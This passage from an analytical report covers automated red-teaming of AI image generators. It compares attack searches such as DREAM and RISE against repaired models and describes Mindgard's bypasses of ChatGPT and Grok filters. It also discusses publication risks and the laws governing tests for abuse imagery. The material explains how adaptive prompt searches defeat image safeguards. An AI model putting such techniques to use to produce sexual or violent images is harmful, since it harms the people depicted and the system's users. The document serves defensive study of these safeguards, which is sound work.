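However, the comparison depends on who judged the new pictures. The figures for the older models are the human-confirmed ones. EURweb says only that the evaluation used criteria calibrated against human reviewers, which could mean that people checked each success or that Gemini decided alone. If Gemini decided alone, the new results should be compared with Gemini's own earlier rates of 15.80% for Nano Banana 2 and 5.06% for GPT-Image-2. The increases would then be about 31% and 54%, and with 500 prompts per test, each would be close to what chance could produce.

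The search may also have had a head start on the newer models. The researchers found that strategies from one run can be used to start a run on another system. If they tested the newer models starting with strategies that had worked on the older ones, part of the increase would come from this head start. They could rule this out by running the search on both generations from the same starting point, with the same number of requests, and repeating each run several times.

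In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, both versions of Images 2.5 did slightly better than Images 2.0 (ChatGPT's name for GPT-Image-2), though the differences were not statistically significant. Both sets of results can be correct, because OpenAI's overall rates came from a prepared set of prompts on many subjects, while RISE looked only for nudity and adapted its prompts to each system. A new model can resist the prompts its developer already knows about and still be easier to break with a search for new ones.

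White Circle has suggested two explanations for the higher rates, according to Watson. More capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, including those that lead to prohibited pictures. Companies may also have put more effort into new capabilities than into safeguards. Watson notes that the company has not proved either explanation. EURweb mentions changes to the generators or their moderation as possible causes, but these are equally uncertain.

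Counts of refused requests would help narrow this down. If the older and newer models refused the same share of a fixed set of prompts, but more of the newer model's pictures were violations, the generator would be the more likely cause. A weaker image filter could have a similar effect, though, if it let through pictures that the old one would have replaced with harmless ones. If the newer model refused far fewer of the same prompts, a change in the filters would be more plausible. Google and OpenAI could settle the question by running their older and newer generators behind the same filters, which outsiders can't do.

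Neither company initially answered Ars Technica's questions about the findings, according to Watson. Infobae reports that White Circle had shared its results with some AI companies through mutual contacts and planned to present the study at NeurIPS in November. White Circle's founder, Denis Shilov, argues that governments should require independent safety tests because developers test their own systems and set their own standards. White Circle is a security company and might gain business from such a rule, but the contrast between its results and OpenAI's is still a good reason for someone other than the developer to run an adaptive test on each new model.

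## From finding to repair: what developers do with the results

Red-teaming protects people only if someone acts on the results. The argument that automated red-teaming makes image generators safer has three premises: failures exist whether or not testers look for them, testers can find them before misusers do, and developers repair what testers find. If the failures didn't already exist, testing would create the danger it is supposed to reduce, and if misusers found them first, every repair would come late. If developers didn't repair the failures, they would only learn more precisely how unsafe their products are.

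### Failures exist before anyone tests for them

The evidence for the first premise is strong. Users of Lexica, the gallery that *ART* searched, had received bloody scenes and naked bodies from harmless prompts before any researcher looked for them. In May 2026, the British security company Mindgard reported to OpenAI that ChatGPT could produce gory and sexualised pictures. Mindgard started from a prompt that people were already sharing as a joke, according to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, which carries a BBC report. According to the same report, in 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute found ways around the safeguards of every AI system it tested.

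The premise is true of weaknesses but only partly true of the prompts that exploit them. A generator that tends to add bodies to wrecked streets has this tendency as soon as its training ends, but a strategy that took White Circle 2,500 requests to develop may not have existed until the company ran its search.

### Who finds a weakness first

Developers can find problems in a model and respond to them before anyone else has it. While preparing Images 2.0, for example, OpenAI checked whether the model could draw infographics that would help a novice make dangerous biological substances. An expert on biological weapons judged that a few of the pictures were accurate enough to potentially help. OpenAI then wrote a policy for such pictures, applied it to all of the generator's inputs and outputs, and tested the monitoring model on 772 pictures of this kind. The company says only that the monitor's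 precision and recall were comparable to those of its text systems, so outsiders can't judge how good the repair is.

No developer can find every problem this way, because there are too many possible prompts to try. Imagine a generator with 100 weaknesses, all equally easy to find, of which the developer has repaired 80. A misuser who finds five of the 100 at random still has a 68% chance that at least one is unrepaired. The repairs do help, since on average only one of the five now works instead of all five. In practice the developer should do somewhat better, because some weaknesses are easier to find than others and both sides will tend to find the easy ones.

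Li and colleagues argue that a tester doesn't need to find every harmful prompt, because training a model to resist a moderate number of varied, representative prompts often protects it against a much broader class of similar ones. The defensive argument depends heavily on this claim, since a repair that worked only for the prompts a tester had found would leave the model vulnerable to nearly all the others.

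### What a developer can repair

In the earlier example, someone asks for a street after a storm and gets a picture with dead bodies in it. The simplest repair is a new rule in the prompt filter that rejects requests for streets after storms. The developer knows exactly what the rule does, and the reported prompt no longer produces the picture. But a request for a street after a flood may still produce bodies, and a weather magazine can no longer use the model to illustrate its article on storms with such a street.

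Li and colleagues' experiments show that the effectiveness of such a filter depends heavily on the prompts. When they put a filter for keywords and gibberish in front of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the success rate of Adversarial Nibbler's human-written prompts for sexual images fell from 28.3% to 4.8%. The rate for DREAM, which could train against the filter, fell only from 92.2% to 67.4%.

Retraining a filter on the failures testers have found should help it recognise cases that no rule covers. In the storm example, the developer would retrain the image filter, because the prompt contains nothing objectionable. The retrained filter can still learn the wrong pattern, for instance by rejecting images of anyone lying on the ground, including sunbathers.

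The developer also has to choose how strict the filter should be. Li and colleagues turned the classifier that scored DREAM's results into a filter. Tightening it until it wrongly blocked 5% of acceptable pictures, up from 1%, cut DREAM's success rate by more than half. If the error rates were the same for everyday pictures, at OpenAI's scale of 4 billion pictures a week, the 1% setting would block about 40 million acceptable pictures a week and the 5% setting about 200 million.

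A developer can also combine several defences. In another test, Li and colleagues used a keyword filter, the safety-tuned model ESD and Stable Diffusion's own image filter together. DREAM's success rate was between 65% and 72% against similar defences used singly, but 37.3% against all three. That is roughly the rate we would expect if each defence stopped its usual share of attacks independently of the others. But false alarms also accumulate. Three independent filters that each block 5% of legitimate requests would together block 14%.

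Further training of the image model is a deeper repair because it changes what the generator draws. One method that Li and colleagues tested, CA, trains the model to respond to a forbidden concept as if it were a related harmless one. The storm generator might learn to draw wrecked streets without bodies. But the model can still respond to indirect descriptions that its training didn't cover, and it may lose abilities that people legitimately need, such as drawing blood for a surgeon's teaching diagram. OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT prohibit extreme gore but make exceptions for scientific, historical, news and artistic contexts.

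Developers can also keep a fixed set of difficult prompts and rerun it on every release. This shows when an update has brought back an old fault. If the set includes legitimate requests, it can also show whether a stricter filter has started to block them. The main danger is that developers gradually adjust the system to these particular prompts, so that the results improve while other weaknesses remain.

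### Does a repair hold for new prompts?

The five safety-tuned models in Li and colleagues' experiments are repaired versions of Stable Diffusion. The table compares how well the repairs worked by showing the share of prompts that produced a sexual image in at least one of three tries. Two collections of prompts were written by people and were the same for every model. The other prompts came from DREAM, which trained against each model separately.

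| Generator | I2P (human-written) | Adversarial Nibbler (human-written) | DREAM (adapted to each model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, unrepaired | 51.5% | 28.3% | 92.2% |
| CA | 11.7% | 3.1% | 76.0% |
| ESD | 9.5% | 1.2% | 72.1% |
| UCE | 10.0% | 30.1% | 89.0% |
| SafeGen | 45.6% | 33.8% | 81.6% |
| RECE | 7.5% | 0.7% | 91.3% |

RECE looks like the best repair on both collections of human-written prompts, but the worst against DREAM. It cut the success rate of I2P's prompts by 85%, but DREAM did almost as well against it as against the unrepaired model. A developer who chose a repair by its I2P results would have picked the one that protected least against an adaptive search like DREAM.

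Results also differ between the two human-written collections. UCE cut the success rate for I2P by four fifths, but the rate for Adversarial Nibbler rose slightly. A good result on one fixed collection may therefore be weak evidence of how well a repair will work on another, even when nobody adapts the prompts to the repair.

These repairs do offer some protection, since an old prompt copied from the internet will usually fail against a model repaired with CA, ESD or RECE. DREAM's results come from a much harder test, which allows about 12 hours of training against the repaired model.

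Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models with DREAM's prompts. They report that this made the models better at resisting harmful prompts, including ones unseen in training, which supports their claim that a limited number of prompts can protect against a broader class. But some definitions of "unseen" are much easier to meet than others.

Suppose a search finds 1,000 prompts that cause failures. The developer trains the generator on 800 of them and holds back 200 for testing. If the failure rate on those 200 falls from 90% to 10%, the repair clearly extends beyond the training prompts. But all 1,000 came from the same prompt writer, so the held-back prompts probably resemble the others. Prompts from people or from a different search would be a harder test. The hardest would be a new search against the repaired generator, because the search can look for whatever the repair missed, and a repair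 that did well on the held-back prompts could still fail badly there.

When prompts repeat, testing a retrained generator on a random sample of them is nearly useless. In FLIRT's most extreme run, about 39 different prompts accounted for all 1,000 iterations. If a developer held back 200 of those iterations at random and trained on the rest, almost every prompt in the test would also be in the training data, so the generator could pass by learning a few dozen prompts. It would be better to hold back whole groups, such as every prompt based on one strategy, and check whether training on the other strategies helps against that one.

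*GenBreak* could serve as the hardest test because it is designed to evaluate generators that already have defences. A developer could train GenBreak's prompt writer against the generator before and after a repair, with the same amount of computing each time, and compare how often it succeeds. This takes more computing than rerunning an old collection of prompts, but it better shows how well the repair will hold up against someone who keeps trying.

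### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI describes its tests of Images 2.0 and 2.5 as automated, and a model graded the pictures for both. The company says it designed the prompts to produce violations across all its safety categories, but it doesn't say in either system card whether people or a language model wrote them. The cards therefore don't show whether OpenAI uses the kind of search that FLIRT, DREAM and RISE use.

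OpenAI also says little about how test results lead to repairs. In the card for Images 2.5, OpenAI reports that it retrained the monitoring model in response to feedback and now trains it to reason about the intent behind a prompt as well as the content policies. Apart from the work on biological risks, it doesn't connect specific findings to specific repairs.

The test for Images 2.5 counts as a standing test set because OpenAI ran the same prompts on the previous model. For four of the nine categories, the table gives the share of prompts that led to an unsafe picture reaching the user. Sunburst and Flare are the two versions of Images 2.5.

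| Category | Images 2.0 | Sunburst | Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% |
| Violence and gore | 1.93% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 2.56% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Wrongdoing | 2.45% | 2.86% | 3.27% |

Some of these improvements look large but are based on very few pictures. The extremism figures are consistent with a set of 39 prompts, of which one failed on Images 2.0 and none failed on the new versions. Zero failures in 39 tests is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 7%.

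The figures for sexual images fit a set of 193 prompts, with four failures for Images 2.0, one for Sunburst and two for Flare. OpenAI compared the models with McNemar's test, which looks only at the prompts where the outcome changed. If four prompts changed and all changed for the better, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this lopsided by luck) would be

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = 0.125$$

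which is above the usual limit of 0.05. So even a perfect new model could not have produced a statistically significant improvement in this category. The old model already passed nearly every test, which leaves the set too easy or too small to measure further progress.

A search that adapts to the new model can supply harder prompts. It can also lead to the opposite conclusion, as when White Circle used such a search and found a higher rate of nudity for Flare than for the previous model.

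The clearest change in OpenAI's results is in how the system avoids unsafe pictures. The share of prompts that ended in a harmless picture rose from 75.2% to 77.0% for Sunburst and 79.4% for Flare, while the share that the filters blocked fell. Both changes were statistically significant, though OpenAI didn't adjust for the large number of comparisons it made. Users may prefer a harmless picture to a refusal, but the numbers come from prompts designed to cause violations. OpenAI doesn't report how often Images 2.5 refuses or alters legitimate requests, though it did for GPT-4o in 2025, so readers can't tell whether the new safeguards make the system less useful.

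### What happened to Mindgard's reports

Mindgard's reports to OpenAI are a good test of the third premise because they show what happened after an outsider found a fault. A person found this fault, but a developer faces the same decisions when a language model finds one.

Mindgard had reported a different fault earlier in the year. According to its *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), the company discovered on January 1 that it could get around OpenAI's guardrails and produce sexualised images of fictitious and real people. It told OpenAI on January 28 and published the finding on February 19. OpenAI later said it had fixed the problem. In June, Mindgard's researchers said an alternative approach still worked and showed the BBC a new image they had made with it.

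Mindgard reported the second fault in May and received only an automated reply. The researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got around the block. After the BBC contacted OpenAI in June, the company took further action and said it had introduced more safeguards against this type of prompt. Mindgard found that small changes to the prompt still produced disturbing pictures. It was still waiting for what it considered a satisfactory fix when it published *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* on July 14.

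OpenAI did respond, so the third premise holds in the weak sense that reporting a fault can lead to a repair. But OpenAI answered publicly only after the BBC called, and in both cases the researchers reported that a variation still worked. A developer that acts mainly on the reports journalists ask about will repair the faults that make good news stories, which aren't necessarily the most harmful.

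Mindgard suspects that OpenAI added a fairly simple classifier and left the model's underlying tendency unchanged. This would explain why small changes defeated the repair, but so would a more thorough retraining that didn't generalise well. The BBC understood that OpenAI was also introducing measures to encourage the model itself not to produce such images. Outsiders can't see which parts of the system changed, and Mindgard sells independent testing, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that companies need it.

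Mindgard's account also lacks success rates from before and after the repair. If the fault had appeared in nine out of ten attempts in May and one in fifty in July, Mindgard could truthfully report that it was still present, even though OpenAI had removed most of the risk. Even with counts, a small retest can be hard to interpret. Reuters tested SpaceXAI's chatbot Grok twice, and in the second round it produced sexualised images in 29 of 43 cases. The rate was lower than in the first round, but Reuters couldn't tell whether the developer had changed the model or its policies, or whether the difference was due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the second-round rate runs from about 53% to 80%.

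The same problem affects a developer checking its own repair. If a prompt causes a violation in 10% of pictures, ten new pictures will all be harmless 35% of the time even if the repair did nothing. The developer needs 29 harmless pictures in a row to bring that chance below 5%, and even then the result would only show that the repair works for this one prompt.

### One prompt and the weakness behind it

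Many different prompts can usually expose the same weakness. If the developer blocks one, the generator can still draw the same picture for anyone who finds different wording. In the Mindgard case, the company's founder, Peter Garraghan, was particularly worried that the model came up with the violent and sexual subjects itself. If he is right, the fault lies at least partly in what the generator tends to draw, and blocking one prompt doesn't change that.

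The value of a partial repair depends on who is using the system. Suppose a new filter blocks 80% of all variations on a harmful prompt. An ordinary user who happens to try one variation is one-fifth as likely to get the harmful picture. A misuser who tries ten variations still has an 89% chance of getting past the filter at least once, if each has an independent 20% chance. The filter therefore prevents most accidents but barely slows down a determined person. People were sharing the original prompt for fun, so even a simple block may have spared some of them from seeing pictures they didn't want.

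Other companies' products may share the weakness. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that, according to Mindgard, the prompt also worked on Grok. The two systems produced different kinds of violent and sexual pictures, which suggests that the prompt exposed tendencies each generator already had. A repair by OpenAI does not protect Grok's users. Mindgard reported the Grok fault on June 12, again received an automated response, and published its account 32 days later.

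Language models could help developers make a better repair from a single report. Seed2Harvest's method of writing variations on a human prompt would give them hundreds of related tests, sorted by strategy. Developers could retrain the filter or the generator on prompts from some of the strategies and use the rest to check whether the repair generalises. The tests should also include harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, because otherwise a filter that rejects everything would pass. Developers could then run a new search against the repaired system.

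Automated searches also make reports harder to handle. DREAM can write effective prompts much faster than a safety team could investigate them. If 900 of 1,000 prompts exploit the same weakness, a developer that counts prompts may report 900 repairs after fixing one problem. Grouping the prompts by the weakness they exploit would show what remains to be fixed, but somebody first has to look at the pictures and work out why they went wrong.

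## Misuse, publication and the law

Developers need prompts that make an image generator fail so they can repair it, but other people can use the same prompts to make forbidden pictures. FLIRT, DREAM and RISE all reward a prompt when it makes the target system produce a harmful picture, so they can be used for either purpose.

A developer wants to find many different failures and estimate accurately how often they occur, which is why so much of the research deals with diversity and the accuracy of judges. A misuser can ignore both, because one working prompt is enough and anyone can judge a picture by eye. But misusers often want a picture of a particular person, and most of these searches accept any picture in a broad category, so a prompt that produces an invented naked person may be useless for undressing a photo of a colleague.

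Automation mainly reduces the skill needed for misuse. In White Circle's experiments on its strict test system, RISE needed about 80 requests per success with the researchers' starting strategy and guidelines, and about 1,000 without them. The difference gives a rough idea of how much skill a finished program can contain, and someone who downloads the program gets this advantage without having to understand how it works.

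### What researchers could publish

A research team can publish its findings without publishing everything that led to them. The risks and benefits differ a lot between the parts.

| Part | Value for defence | Value for misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Findings, such as success rates | Show which systems and categories need work | Small, apart from the knowledge that an attack is possible |
| Search code | Others can repeat the test on new systems | A working tool for people with the hardware and some skill |
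| Trained prompt writer | A ready supply of new tests | The same supply, with little skill needed |
| Strategies | Explain a weakness in general terms | A source of new prompts when old ones stop working |
| Exact prompts | Show whether a repair works for known cases | Ready to copy until the developer blocks them |
| Pictures | Outsiders can check the judge's verdicts | The harmful content itself |

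Exact prompts may not work for long on a guarded commercial product, even though they look like the most dangerous text on this list. Only 0.8% of DREAM's published prompts succeeded on DALL·E 3 when White Circle tried them. Strategies are likely to last longer because a language model can use them to write new prompts after the developer has blocked the old ones. They are also more useful to the developer, who can look for the weakness behind them. This is a good reason to share strategies only with the developer, at least until it has fixed the weakness.

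Developers of open-weight models can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, so a prompt that works on one of those copies will keep working. But the copy's owner can also remove the filters or retrain the model, which makes such a prompt less useful.

### What they chose to release

| Work | Released or promised | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| FLIRT | Code | |
| *ART* | Datasets and trained models | |
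| DREAM | At least 2,048 prompts | |
| Seed2Harvest, by Quaye and colleagues | Code, strategies and helper prompts | The expanded prompts |
| *RISE* | Promised on publication: the program, a local test system, and the judge's criteria for nudity, graphic violence and self-injury | Strategies, final prompts, unsafe pictures, and the criteria for hate and suicide |

Withholding Seed2Harvest's expanded prompts probably gives little protection. The human-written seeds are public, the paper explains all seven strategies with examples, and its appendix contains the instructions for the language models. With the code as well, someone could generate a similar set in about 12 hours of computing.

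The White Circle researchers plan to release the program that finds strategies but not the strategies it found. Anyone who wants those would have to run the search, which takes expensive hardware and thousands of requests to a service whose operator may notice them and close the account.

*RISE* withholds some of the judge's criteria. A description of a violation isn't an attack by itself, but the program can search for whatever its criteria describe, so the two together make a working tool. A misuser could write new criteria for hate or suicide, but writing good ones is harder, since a search with a poor judge tends to exploit the judge's mistakes. Withholding the criteria therefore makes misuse take more time and expertise but doesn't rule it out.

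Secrecy also makes research harder to check. White Circle could audit earlier work partly because other teams had released RPG-RT's code, *ART*'s models and DREAM's prompts. JANUS had no public code or seeds at the time, so White Circle had to write its own version, and JANUS's failure on DALL·E 3 may be partly due to that version. Outsiders will face a worse problem with RISE, because they can rerun the program but, without the original pictures, can't check the success rates that White Circle's own staff confirmed. The company could solve this by letting a few independent researchers see the pictures under a confidentiality agreement.

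### How much harm does publication add?

The harm that matters in deciding whether to publish is marginal harm, meaning the harm beyond what would have happened anyway. A new method adds little harm if misusers can easily get the same pictures elsewhere. There is now good evidence that they can for one of the most harmful uses of image models, making fake nude images of real people without their consent.

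In *Unmoderated by Design*, written for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models. The platform hosts 1.5 million "Spaces", small apps that let people run a model in their browser. On June 25, 2026, the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task, up to 100 for each. For those that produce pictures or video, they had a language model check the source code for filters. It found output filters in 3% of these Spaces and input filters in none.

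Missing filters would matter less if the models refused harmful requests. To test this, the researchers took the nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces, gave each an AI-generated picture of a person, and asked in plain words for an undressed version. Seven of them produced one. The test didn't require technical skill or searching for a prompt that worked. Nine models are too few to estimate a rate for open models in general, but a visitor to the site is likely to find these first.

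To find out what people use such tools for, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests for a week and answered each with an error message. They collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A vision-language model classified 73% as sexual, and 83% of those, or about three in five of all requests, as attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture. Only 3.6% of the requests involved recognisable people such as celebrities, so most of the others seem to have targeted private individuals, though some of the people in the pictures may have been AI-generated.

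Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they didn't advertise their Spaces as sexual. But the figure may be too high, because someone who got an error message might have reworded the request several times, and each version would count separately. To protect users' privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or addresses, so they can't tell how many people sent the requests. They checked some of the model's classifications by hand but don't report its accuracy.

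The researchers also considered whether their report could help people find and misuse these tools. They decided that not publishing would do more harm, because thousands of people were already using the tools, and they told Hugging Face about the findings before publication. I think they were right to publish the main findings, but the case for printing a page of explicit user requests is weaker. The page shows how degrading the requests are, but a description would have conveyed most of that.

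AI Forensics' next project has a sharper dual-use problem. In August, the organisation announced on its project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), that it had built a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can produce intimate pictures of people without their consent, and had run it on Hugging Face's Spaces. The platform could use the results to remove or restrict apps, but publishing them would give people a directory of working tools.

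Such testing can also find unsafe models that look harmless. Han (2026) audited open image generators in *Open Models, Open Risks* and found some whose unsafe behaviour appeared only under systematic evaluation, and others that openly advertised sexual content. The high-risk cases were reported to Hugging Face, which can act on them.

### Why open models don't settle the question

Publishing attacks on commercial products may do harm even if open models can produce the same pictures, because people differ in which tools they know and are willing to use.

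Suppose 1,000 people want to make a fake nude from a photo of someone they know, and a researcher publishes a method that works on a popular chatbot. If 900 of them already know an open tool that does this, the method changes little for them. If the other 100 use only the chatbot, and the method raises their chance of success from 2% to 30%, about 28 more people will succeed. In this example, the open tools remove most of the marginal harm of publication, but those 28 people could still do serious damage.

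The open route may also become harder to use if Hugging Face adds filters or regulators force such apps offline. More people would then turn to whatever still works, and a strategy that added little harm when a researcher published it could become valuable to them. The researcher can't take it back, though the commercial product may have been repaired by then.

The evidence also covers only one kind of request. Commercial generators may be better than open ones at following complicated instructions, such as a request for convincing propaganda with readable text. Bouchaud and Semenzin did not test such requests or any commercial product. IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children* attributes to their report a comparison with Gemini and ChatGPT that the report does not contain.

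The argument that open models already make the same pictures available would also justify removing the guardrails from commercial products, which few people would accept. Guardrails at least prevent accidents and discourage casual misuse, and publishing a method for defeating them makes them less of a deterrent.

This suggests that researchers should treat different parts of their findings differently when deciding what to publish. Success rates and descriptions of a weakness reveal little that a determined misuser couldn't work out, but publishing a strategy that still works on a current product can cause harm, especially by helping people who would otherwise give up after a refusal.

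### Which test pictures are illegal to make

For most kinds of harmful image, a tester can generate an example, record the failure and delete the file. Sexual images of children are an exception, because making or possessing them is a crime in many countries, whatever the purpose. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that developers and child-protection groups therefore couldn't test directly whether a model produces such material, and most companies relied on indirect and imperfect methods.

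Governments want to change this because AI-generated abuse videos are increasing rapidly. The UK government's factsheet on the new law, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, identified 3,443 such videos in 2025. It reports a one-year increase of 26,385%, which means there were about 13 in 2024. Better detection may explain part of the rise, but hardly all of it.

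In November 2025, the UK government proposed letting authorised organisations test whether models can generate child abuse images. Its announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, presented the change to the House of Lords that month as a defence for authorised persons, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

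Section 111 of the resulting law, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, has been in force since June 29, 2026. It lets the government create defences, through regulations, for people it has authorised. According to a UK government policy paper, Parliament must approve a draft of those regulations. The Act does not itself permit any test, and section 111 does not protect a tester until regulations are in force and the tester is authorised under them.

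The government can attach conditions to an authorisation, withdraw it, charge fees and make some breaches a crime punishable by a fine. The power covers offences involving images of children, extreme pornography and intimate images of adults, so regulations could protect someone who tests whether an app undresses people in photos. AISI is helping to design the conditions and safeguards.

The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted to produce sexual images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years. The official text still listed this offence as not in force in August 2026. It covers any "thing" made for creating or helping to create such images, including programs and electronic information. On that wording, a language model trained to write prompts for this purpose could also count, although no court has decided the point.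 The UK government describes the targets as offenders who optimise models for abuse, not ordinary AI developers. The accused has a defence if they prove that they acted to prevent or investigate crime.

British testers also face legal risks when they use images of adults. Since February 6, 2026, it has been a crime to create an intimate image of an adult, or ask someone else to create one, without consent or a reasonable belief in consent, according to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks*. A tester who uploads a stranger's photo to see whether an app will undress her could therefore commit this offence. AI Forensics avoided harming a real person by using an AI-generated picture.

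US federal law bans the production and possession of sexual images of children, including computer-generated pictures that are indistinguishable from photographs of a real child. A separate obscenity law also covers drawings. As of 2025, neither law had an exception for people testing AI systems. A narrow defence existed for someone who possessed fewer than three such images and promptly destroyed or reported them, which might help after an accident but doesn't suit a planned series of tests. The exact boundary of the law is uncertain because the Supreme Court limited in 2002 how far Congress can ban images made without any real child, and a company is unlikely to risk prosecution to clarify it.

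The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of adults without their consent, including AI-generated images. It does not make creating them a crime, so a test image that stays private falls outside this offence, although state laws may differ.

A 2024 European Union directive requires member states to criminalise creating sexually explicit fakes of people without their consent and then making them public. Like the American law, the directive would not cover a picture that a tester never shares, but national laws can be stricter.

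A further ban applies from December 2, 2026. According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, it covers AI systems designed to create intimate images without consent, systems without reasonable safeguards against this, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The EU's member states still had to adopt the measure when Bouchaud and Semenzin wrote their report, but the National Law Review reported that it entered into force on July 27.

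The ban could increase demand for red-teaming, because a company can hardly show that its safeguards are reasonable without testing them. Deciding which test it has to pass is difficult. If regulators accept a fixed set of prompts, companies have little reason to run the harder test, a search that adapts to their system.

The EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing on a system before it goes on the market. That exemption doesn't override national criminal law on abuse images, so it doesn't give European developers the legal protection Britain is trying to introduce.

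### Testing without making the pictures

Developers can still lawfully learn something about this risk. Without running the generator, they can test whether a prompt filter refuses a request. They can also screen training data against lists of known illegal files and test the model's behaviour on related subjects that are legal. None of these methods shows what the complete system would produce.

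A partial test can overstate or understate how many violations get through. Judging by OpenAI's figures for Images 2.0 in instant mode, a test of the prompt filter alone would find nearly six times as many violations getting through as a test of both filters. A test could understate the number if the prompt filter recognises every request on a prepared list but people word theirs differently.

*Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes looking for signs that a model was trained on illegal images, without generating any. The method combines four kinds of analysis, including inspecting the model's parameters, but the paper leaves controlled experiments to future work. The method might help police or hosting platforms identify models built for abuse. It would be less useful to a developer whose model was never trained on such images but can still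 produce them by combining other things it has learned.

### Protection for good-faith researchers

Outside researchers face risks beyond criminal law. Someone who sends thousands of prohibited requests to a commercial generator looks like someone misusing the system, and the company may close their account or sue them for breaching its terms. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) propose that AI companies promise not to suspend or sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find.

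The case for such a promise is that independent tests, such as White Circle's test of OpenAI's newer model, can find things companies miss or don't publish. If a company can end an unwelcome study by closing an account, researchers may avoid the topics where their work is most useful, and the public mainly sees the results companies choose to report.

The strongest objection is that a misuser can claim to be a researcher. An automated filter can't tell the two apart by their requests, and by the time a person has checked the claim, the pictures exist. The company could approve researchers in advance, but then it would be choosing its own critics. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted organisations could vet applicants instead, which reduces the conflict of interest but may exclude skilled people without the right connections.

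A company also can't waive other people's rights, so its promise doesn't bind a prosecutor or a woman whose photo a tester has used without asking. Only the law can protect testers from those risks, but a broad exemption could become a loophole if anyone found with illegal images could say they were testing a model.

Britain plans to let the government authorise a small number of organisations to test models under strict conditions. This makes it hard for people who want to misuse models to pose as testers, but it doesn't change the legal position of most independent researchers. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, supports the plan but argues that testing should be compulsory, according to The Decoder's *UK plans pre-release AI testing to prevent child abuse imagery*. If testing is voluntary, a company that doesn't want to know what its model can do could decline to apply.

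Restricting tests to a small, licensed group makes sense for abuse images, because creating or keeping even one is harmful and few organisations need to do it. That restriction would be excessive for tests with gore or nudity that involve only invented adults, because testers can delete the pictures and having many independent teams is much more useful. A broad promise from companies suits those tests better, provided that researchers use no real person's likeness and report serious weaknesses before publishing them.

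### The people who look at the pictures

Someone still has to look at the images that red-teaming produces. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by content moderators who said the work had harmed their mental health. Red-teaming may involve fewer images than content moderation, but the search is designed to find the worst ones.

Automated judges reduce this exposure, and Bouchaud and Semenzin used one partly to protect their team. But the audit of earlier judges required people to look at the pictures, and the labelling alone took roughly 4,000 judgements. Having several people label each picture makes the results more reliable but multiplies the exposure.

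Sampling can reduce the number of pictures that people need to see. If a judge flags 2,000 pictures, checking a random 100 of them estimates its precision to within about 10 percentage points. Halving that margin of error would take 400 pictures. A team can decide beforehand what margin it can accept and check only as many pictures as that requires.

Blurring the pictures or showing them in grey may make the work easier, but it can also hide the details that separate a borderline picture from an explicit one. Testers could start with the blurred version and reveal the original only when they need it. They should also be able to refuse a category or stop without giving a reason. That is harder in a small research team, where the authors may be labelling the pictures themselves with a conference deadline approaching.
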